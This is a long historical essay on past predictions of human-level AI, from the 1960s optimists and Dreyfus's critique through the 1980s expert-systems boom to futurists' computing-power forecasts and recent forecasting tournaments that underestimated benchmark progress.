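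Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, largely agreed with Pierce. He told the same panel that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, which would be very hard to invent. In 1963, he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But he also expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs in the next ten or twenty years.

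Dreyfus was the most thorough critic. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, hired him through his brother to evaluate its AI programme, according to Brey (2001). His 1965 report covered game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In most of them he found early success on simple tasks, then much slower progress than people expected. One of his examples was a program that proved theorems in geometry. A leading authority had praised it for finding a proof, missed by "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years", of one of the first theorems in Euclid, that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. Pappus had published the same proof around 300 AD. The program's creator wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

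Dreyfus thought all these difficulties had the same cause. A chess player first notices something, such as an undefended rook, that shows him where to look, and then considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Programs could only count out. They did well at tasks where that was enough, but he saw no reason to think that more counting out would ever produce the ability to zero in. He ridiculed researchers who defined progress as any movement towards the final goal, because by that definition the first man to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

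AI researchers took this badly. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* to prove that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". Muehlhauser expected to agree with the researchers, but when he read the 1965 report he found it largely correct about the methods of its time, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was less accurate about the limits of computers, claiming that real progress on the hard tasks would need machines entirely different from digital computers. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion mainly by searching an enormous number of possible moves, and ordinary digital computers later became good at recognising patterns once people trained them on examples instead of writing rules for them.

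By 1964, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed that work, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close, but that they had solved only the easy ones. In 1966, a government committee known as ALPAC reported that no machine had translated a general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. American funding for machine translation research then largely ended.

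In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI research in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council. He approved of industrial automation and of studying how the brain works, but not of ambitious attempts to combine them in a science of machine intelligence. His report is weaker evidence than its fame suggests because, according to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

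Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for under fifteen hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits that he can't know this, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next. A reader in the 1960s would also have found bad critics, such as the librarian Mortimer Taube, whose 1961 book against AI relied on a misuse of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. On the face of it, Dreyfus, a philosopher attacking famous computer scientists, didn't look much more promising.

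His estimate is still plausible for the second half of the 1960s, because most of the evidence Dreyfus used came from AI researchers. Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising his programs were at least partly unsolved. Two leading researchers on pattern recognition had written that no program could yet invent its own tests for telling patterns apart, and that they could "barely guess" how to change this. A careful reader in 1957 would have had much less evidence, since the programs were new and no deadline had passed. Even in 1965, such a reader could have seen that the reasons for expecting human-level machines soon were poor, but not whether the missing ideas would take ten years or a hundred.

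### How many people believed it

The famous quotations come from a handful of people. Most early publications in AI don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may simply have had less reason to write about it. The only survey from the period is one that Michie reported in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They gave these answers when asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

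| Expected arrival | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. About eighteen people wrongly expected human-level machines by the early 1990s. A majority expected them within fifty years, or by 2022. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident anyone was, so a respondent who chose "within 20 years" may have been nearly certain or just guessing.

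The survey could understate or overstate the optimism of the period. It took place in 1972, after the ALPAC report and Dreyfus's critique, and the same people might have been more hopeful in 1965. But people who work on machine intelligence are likely to be more optimistic about it than other scientists.

The first wave was a false alarm, but a narrower one than its reputation suggests. Several of the field's most eminent researchers predicted human-level machines within about twenty years, and they had working programs to support their predictions. As far as anyone can tell, most of their colleagues did not agree with the date. The number of past alarms therefore depends on whether we count bold forecasts by leading researchers, which this wave had, or a general belief among experts that such machines were twenty years away, which it apparently lacked.

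### Whether a winter followed

Haigh disputes the claim, common in popular histories, that the disappointments led to a first "AI winter", a period of reduced interest and funding, from about 1974 to 1980. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was attracting a rising share of computer scientists. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the supposed winter.

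He thinks the story of an AI winter comes from a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had given these laboratories large sums without asking for particular results. From 1973, Congress let the agency fund only research with a direct military use, because of worries during the Vietnam War about the armed forces' power over universities. That rule would have hurt the laboratories even if AI had been going well.

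Society membership measures interest, though, and is weak evidence about funding. Translation research lost its American funding, as did most work on networks like the perceptron after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had serious limits. The British government stopped supporting AI at all but two universities. Haigh's figures make a general winter unlikely but are compatible with several local ones. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, even counts 1975 as the start of a boom, which turned into the rush for commercial "expert systems" in the 1980s.

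Expectations of human-level machines did shrink. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility, even though more people were joining the field every year. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited the MIT laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found AI in "explosive growth". He recalled that when he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

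## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

As general intelligence came to look harder to build, some researchers tried instead to copy what one kind of specialist knows. They built expert systems, programs that make decisions in a narrow field by following rules collected from specialists. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Much of that business soon collapsed. Whether this was a second false alarm depends on what people expected the money to produce.

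### From interviews to rules

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, did the most to promote expert systems. By the 1970s, many AI researchers had decided that a program needed extensive knowledge of its subject as well as clever methods of reasoning. Feigenbaum's first system, Dendral, predicted the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. A later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

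Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM describes how people built expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules, each with an action to take under certain conditions. The rules went into an inference engine, a general program that repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions hold and carries it out. The engineer then ran test cases, and when the system got one wrong, she traced the chain of rules back to the mistake and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

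The University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives a made-up rule in the style of XCON, a famous expert system that worked out how to put computers together. In plain English, it goes roughly like this:

- If the current task is to give a cabinet a power supply, and the cabinet needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of free space, then install a power supply, subtract 7 from the free space and make the power cord the current task.

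A second rule might be:

- If the current task is the power cord and the order doesn't include one, then add one to the order.

Suppose a customer orders a cabinet that needs 6 amps and has 10 units of free space, but forgets the cord. The first rule's conditions hold, so the engine installs the power supply, leaving 3 units of space, and changes the task. The second rule now applies instead of the first, so the engine adds the cord. A real order for a large computer took about a thousand steps like these.

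### XCON and the forty million dollars

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers individually. A typical order had about 90 components, from a list of 420. About a fifth of orders lacked something essential, and some included parts that would not work together, so technical editors had to check the orders and work out how to assemble each machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this job with ordinary programs.

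*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, built the program he called R1 and DEC called XCON. He spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC, read its two manuals repeatedly, and within about four months had a version that could handle simple orders. DEC's specialists then pointed out the program's mistakes, and he corrected its rules. In *The Formative Years*, a longer account from 1981, McDermott wrote that he was surprised that the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The program grew from about 250 rules to about 750 in five months.

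In late 1979, six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and thought the system would probably do the job better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses.

XCON also did very little searching, because at nearly every step its rules picked out an acceptable next move and it seldom had to backtrack. Dreyfus had complained that the programs of the 1960s could go through possibilities one by one but could not zero in on the ones that mattered. With XCON, people had zeroed in beforehand and written down the results. This worked well for VAX computers, but people would have to repeat the work for every new subject.

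DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig give about the same figure for XCON alone in 1986, while Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million and says the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Even the lower figure was impressive. XCON did a job that DEC had been paying people to do, whereas SHRDLU had moved imaginary blocks. According to Haigh, almost every textbook or magazine article about expert systems mentioned XCON.

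XCON was good evidence that an expert system could make money, but much weaker evidence that most would. McDermott thought he had been lucky in his choice of problem. The VAX task was "a perfect size", hard enough to be interesting without straining the methods of the time. He had nearly started with DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them, and he believed that DEC would then probably never have adopted XCON.

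The test also made XCON look more reliable than it was. DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right, but from May to December 1980 its factories reported problems with about 40% of them. People caused roughly two-fifths of those problems by entering the order wrongly or misunderstanding the result, which leaves XCON at fault in about a quarter of all orders. McDermott said this was because XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

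Other expert systems saved far less than XCON. Russell and Norvig report that the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and saved about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 per system. XCON saved at least 250 times that average.

### Companies and governments join in

By the late 1980s, nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. A founder of an expert-systems company recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts total investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Some of that money went to makers of Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used.

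Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build what Russell and Norvig call "intelligent computers" that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a threat to the United States. He warned that Japan had overtaken American manufacturers of televisions and motorcycles and would do the same in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), with government support. Britain's Alvey programme restored the AI funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report, and Europe set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

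The four government programmes backing this technology were closer to one judgement that it was about to matter than to four separate ones. The Americans were reacting to Japan, and politicians in several countries shared the belief that leadership in computing would soon be worth more than traditional manufacturing. Much of the excitement behind the programmes was also about computers in general.

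DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military uses, including self-driving vehicles. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster. Speech recognition went well, but most of the rest disappointed, and budget cuts made things worse. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. The assumption was wrong for the 1980s, but the vehicle project had paid for work at Carnegie Mellon that later developments built on.

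The most ambitious project was Cyc, at MCC. Doug Lenat wanted to give a program the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write out an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge in a form the program could use. He expected that the program could then learn everything else by reading books and newspapers.

Haigh writes that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million, starting in 1983. These figures are more likely for MCC as a whole, which also worked on chip design and on how people use computers. If 400 people had worked on Cyc from 1983, they would have reached Lenat's figure of 2,000 person-years by 1988 and more than doubled it by 1994, when MCC began to fall apart and a private company took over the project. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became able to educate itself, partly because its builders could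 not make such a large body of knowledge consistent.

### The warning of 1984

In 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual conference, which by then felt like a trade show. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The panel's chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON), said that researchers with more than about four years in the field felt a "deep unease" that expectations were too high.

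He described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's vehicles would not work, the Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

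Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He said that many of the people in the new corporate AI groups had started out by reading a book about AI, and that their employers would eventually complain to senior defence officials about having spent millions and got nothing. He also said that ten years earlier he had thought he could solve his research problems in ten years, and that he now thought fifty might not be enough.

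At the height of the boom, Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably grow. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would do much harm, because customers who got a useful program would be pleased even if they had hoped for a better one. An audience member then said he couldn't see any successful expert systems other than DEC's R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history", and asked for examples. McDermott, one of the best-informed people in the field, named several but admitted that he didn't know how much companies used most of them or how much money they saved.

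Haigh slightly overstates the case in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster "was taking place just as described". DARPA dropped its vehicle within McDermott's five years and many companies lost interest, but the leading start-ups lasted much longer than he feared. According to Senator, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation survived until larger firms bought them in the late 1990s, and Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007. The winter was also not worldwide, since AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

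### Why the boom ended

Expert systems took a lot of work to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was developing a new programming language to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

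Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but maintaining the systems also took scarce expertise. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of working at DEC, Stephen Polit called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. The first group DEC assigned to maintain XCON consisted mostly of engineers who were not experts in AI and had never used the program's language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later gave its trainees a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Haigh, citing *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an account by DEC's own team, reports that 59 technical staff were maintaining the company's expert systems by 1989.

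DEC could afford this. Even if each of the 59 people cost DEC $200,000 a year, which is a generous guess, the total would have been about $12 million, less than half the lowest estimate of what XCON saved. A company whose expert system saved $100,000 a year could hardly have paid for one such person. This is probably why XCON was such a poor guide to the rest of the market, although the program itself did what people said it did.

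Expert systems also failed on problems at or beyond the limits of their subjects. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that the typical system focused on a single task and often did not specify the limits of its knowledge. A program with rules about blood infections might look for an infection in any patient, including one with a broken leg. The programs could not learn from their mistakes, so people had to notice each problem and write new rules.

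Even a program that worked could be less useful than it sounded. Senator points out that automating diagnosis did little for doctors, who spend only a small part of their time on it. Many start-ups had the more basic problem of selling shells, which were inference engines without any rules, when the main cost of an expert system was collecting the rules.

General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more customers than Lisp machines and soon overtook them at much lower prices. Wikipedia's *AI winter*, in a copy from 2014, dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. The Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

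Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. University researchers and their associates turned both bold ideas into companies at about the same time, but database companies such as Oracle became enormously successful. This suggests that the trouble was mainly with expert systems themselves, not with the economy or impatient customers. Some expert-system technology survived inside other products, including Oracle's database, which eventually added rule-based processing.

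### Useful tools or thinking machines

People in the 1980s expected too much of expert systems, but they did not necessarily expect human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about narrow programs with commercial uses. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, recalled believing at the time that broad AI might be many years away, but that programs could soon copy experts' decisions on narrow tasks.

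Press coverage was more skeptical than its headlines suggested. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with a comparison of genuine machine intelligence to the industrial revolution and the question of whether a breakthrough was close. The rest described how hard it was to make even simple programs work and concluded that computer "thought" would need many more years to rise above "the idiot level". Two years later, the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering but argued that they had no better claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs.

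Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when computers would match it, so their forecasts did not depend on expert systems.

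This evidence is weaker than it looks. Muehlhauser warns that the collection's compilers may have included whatever was easiest to find. He also knows of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005, so researchers' unpublished beliefs are mostly unknown. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that only five years earlier, AI people "used to go around talking about" cloning the human mind. He gave no names or dates, but his recollection suggests that bold predictions continued in conversation after they had largely disappeared from print.

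The ambitions of the big projects are better evidence against Muehlhauser's view. Cyc was meant to read and understand a newspaper and go on learning by itself. Lenat's plan called for 2,000 person-years of work, which a hundred people could have finished in twenty years, so it implied that something like general understanding was within reach by the early 2000s. The Fifth Generation project planned to build its intelligent computers in only ten years.

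A machine that learns by reading might still be unable to do most intellectual work as well as people, and Lenat's estimate concerned only the effort one project would need. The Fifth Generation is an even weaker example of a false alarm. Its name and slogans were grand, but a computer that people could talk to in ordinary Japanese would still be far from one that could do everyone's job. When Feigenbaum used the project to frighten Americans, he warned that they would lose an industry. If he had believed that Japan was ten years from building machines as clever as people, he would surely have mentioned it.

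A better argument that the boom was a false alarm about transformative AI starts from Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules could match a skilled professional. If he was right, companies could have automated one profession after another without anybody building a general intelligence, and the combined effect might have been as large as the industrial revolution. Some people expected expert systems to spread very widely. A property developer told Schank that he wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied that this was exactly what expert systems were.

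John McDermott, who talked to the companies that bought expert systems, told a panel that some people had a "science fiction view" of computers but never expected a program to replace them personally within a week or two. He often suggested a grander role for a program than the customer had in mind. Muehlhauser is probably right that, although some people in the 1980s thought machines would soon match human intelligence, there is little sign that most researchers believed this or that most investors were paying for it.

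The boom therefore belongs in some counts of past false alarms but not others. An estimate of how often informed people wrongly announce that human-level machine intelligence is near should exclude it or count it as a doubtful case. Because so few episodes are on record, this choice noticeably changes the rate. An estimate of how often surges in AI investment are not followed by transformative AI should certainly include the boom, since companies and governments spent billions of dollars and transformative AI did not follow. If most of them were only hoping for useful tools, such spending is weaker evidence that human-level machines are near, because an AI boom can happen even when few people expect them.

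## Forecasts that ran too fast and too slow since 1990

The best-known forecasters of the 1990s paid more attention to how fast computers were improving than to what AI programs could do. Like Hans Moravec in the 1980s, they extended this trend until machines would match the human brain. Some of their dates have passed, while others are still years or decades away. More recently, forecasters have made hundreds of predictions about AI looking months or a few years ahead, and many were too cautious.

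### Dates from computing power

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) concluded that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

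His dates had moved a good deal by then, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974, he thought that a trillion operations a second would be enough and that an Apollo-scale effort could achieve this in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he expected a supercomputer to get there in about twenty years if it received as much effort as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. In the mid-1980s, he raised the requirement to 10 trillion and predicted a $10,000 computer that powerful by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s, he raised it to 100 trillion and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that by about 2030.

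Hardware has largely kept to Moravec's schedule. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few trillion instructions a second, which was enough for human-level intelligence by his estimate from the 1970s. In 2025, Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second and cost about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in late-1990s dollars. But neither the supercomputers nor the graphics card produced human-level machine intelligence. Moravec knew somebody would still have to develop the programs, and he thought that work should be done on fast computers. His adviser, John McCarthy, had thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas.

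Moravec's forecast for robots failed more clearly. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he suggested that the first "universal robots", which people could program for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2010. They would need 5 billion instructions a second, about the power of a lizard's brain. Ordinary computers were faster than that by 2010, but nobody could buy such a robot.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, based this largely on the trend in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years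 ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet come.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If the brain was much more powerful than most researchers believed, improvements in hardware might level off in the early 2000s, before computers caught up. Individual processors almost stopped getting faster around 2005, but total computing power kept growing because engineers used more of them at once. The leveling off that Vinge described therefore never really happened.

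Forecasts based on computing power tend to agree even when the forecasters disagree about how much is needed to match the brain. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought computers might be ten billion times too weak to do so. If computing power doubled every year, the rate Moravec gave for the 1990s, even that gap would close in about 33 years. But all the forecasts assume computing power is the main thing missing, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

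The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been the most consistent of the three. He predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 in his books of 1999 and 2005, according to the publisher's notes to his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He still holds to that date, and to 2045 for the singularity, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is supposedly always twenty years away. The comparison fits Moravec's early forecasts much better than Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil's predicted wait for human-level machines has fallen from thirty years to three since 1999.

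Kurzweil's 2045 date is less well supported. It is roughly when he expects the computing power produced to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that there is no clear reason why the world should change at that level rather than in the early 2030s, when he already expects extraordinary machines.

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with people, and tries to tell which is which. The bet is still open. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). But a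 machine could pass and still be unable to do much of the intellectual work that people do.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were wrong. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers judged 105 of them and found 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. They could not decide on the rest. Many of the worst failures were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images, so the total is weak evidence about his judgement of AI.

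One of Kurzweil's failed predictions does concern the hardware behind his AI forecast. He expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain by 2019, at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Future and Cosmos' *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did about 11 trillion, which makes Kurzweil's figure about 1,800 times higher.

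Kurzweil could still be right that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, but partly for the wrong reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* explains that he expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain. Companies instead built today's language models mainly by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | Status in October 2026 |
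|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Missed the first date; second still open |
| Kurzweil: a $4,000 computer as powerful as the brain | 1999 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Moravec: universal robots | 2000 | Perhaps 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: human-level machine intelligence | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |
| Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*: machines start to rival human intelligence | 1999 | 2050 | Open |

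The futurists therefore add less to the list of false alarms than their reputation suggests. Vinge's thirty-year forecast is the only expired one in the table that concerns human-level or greater intelligence, and he allowed for it to come up to seven years late. None of the three men claimed in the 1990s that such machines were only a few years away.

### Watson, driverless cars and radiologists

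The most famous AI disappointments of the 2010s involved AI meant for particular jobs. In February 2011, IBM's Watson, a program that answered questions in ordinary English, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then promoted it as an adviser to doctors, especially on cancer. In 2013, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its "mission" to end cancer. The center spent about $62 million before shelving the project. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from another Watson cancer product. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022.

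Watson's failure is closer to those of the expert systems. It was not a false alarm about human-level machine intelligence, because IBM had promised a product for one profession. Winning a quiz showed that the program could find facts in a large body of text, but treating cancer also takes judgement about incomplete records and patients who don't fit the usual pattern.

Carmakers gave firmer dates for driverless cars. In 2016, Ford promised to put cars without steering wheels into commercial ride services by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as robotaxis the following year. Neither happened. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By 2026, it was selling driverless rides in several American cities, though almost all car trips worldwide still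 had a human driver.

The promise therefore came true in a few places, but the technology spread far more slowly than predicted. Rare events are a large part of the difficulty, because a car that drives well for a month can still do something dangerous the next day. Moravec had seen the same problem with industrial robots. Customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, and would accept only those that went at least six months between mistakes.

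Unlike most of the people who made these promises, the roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a public score. On 1 January 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates attached, some as late as 2050. He began scoring them annually with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*.

Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Programs now match specialists at finding certain problems on scans, and many hospitals use them, but radiologists are still in demand and American hospitals are still training new ones. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he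 had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His mistake is more informative than Watson's failure because the technology worked fairly well. He was largely right that machines would become good at reading scans, but that wasn't enough to predict what would happen to radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. All three episodes help show how long it takes for a good test result to change an industry, but they don't belong in a count of past forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

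### Forecasters who were too cautious

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money. Its 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the real values tended to be higher or lower than forecasters expected.

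Taking all the questions together, he found no bias in either direction. But this hid opposite errors on different subjects:

| Subject | Error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI tests, or benchmarks | Forecasters expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Forecasters expected too much |
| Number of research papers | Forecasters expected too much |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' value | Forecasters expected slightly too much, but this could be chance |

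These results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag, as happened in radiology. Prieto is cautious about this reading. Some of the questions on computing power were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend on conference dates. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023.

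The forecasters were also not especially accurate. They beat a guess that treated every allowed value as equally likely on about 70% of the questions, but their average score was much lower than is usual on Metaculus. When they overestimated progress, they were often very wrong, with the actual value in the bottom tenth of their predicted range.

A smaller contest gave a more dramatic result. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked skilled forecasters to predict scores on two difficult benchmarks. One, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and the other, MATH, of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, compares their predictions with the best scores a year later:

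| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. Forecasters also underestimated training costs. In a 2022 tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

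Surveys of AI researchers give a more mixed result. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander found that their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The researchers overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated progress in language.

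Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and none later. None could have been late yet, because the earliest date they had given for any milestone was 2024. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, including a poker victory in 2019 that the researchers expected in 2027, so some researchers may not have followed the news.

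The better evidence is that, about three months later, ChatGPT reached five milestones the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Experts were still too cautious about at least one benchmark in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, describes a survey of forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. It concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

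A reader's comment under the post makes this less impressive. The score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The four best models before it had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance from three to five is smaller than the individual scores suggest. The experts were still wrong, since they had expected models to take five years to reach the 2030 score. The same institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark.

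### What the underestimates show

The recent record does not support a general rule that AI takes longer than people predict. Doubling the wait in every AI forecast, as someone who knows only about the first wave might do, would have made Ford's promise and Hinton's remark more accurate. But it would have made Steinhardt's contestants even more wrong, because they had already expected too little progress. Narrower rules may still be reasonable, such as being sceptical when a company says how soon its product will be everywhere.

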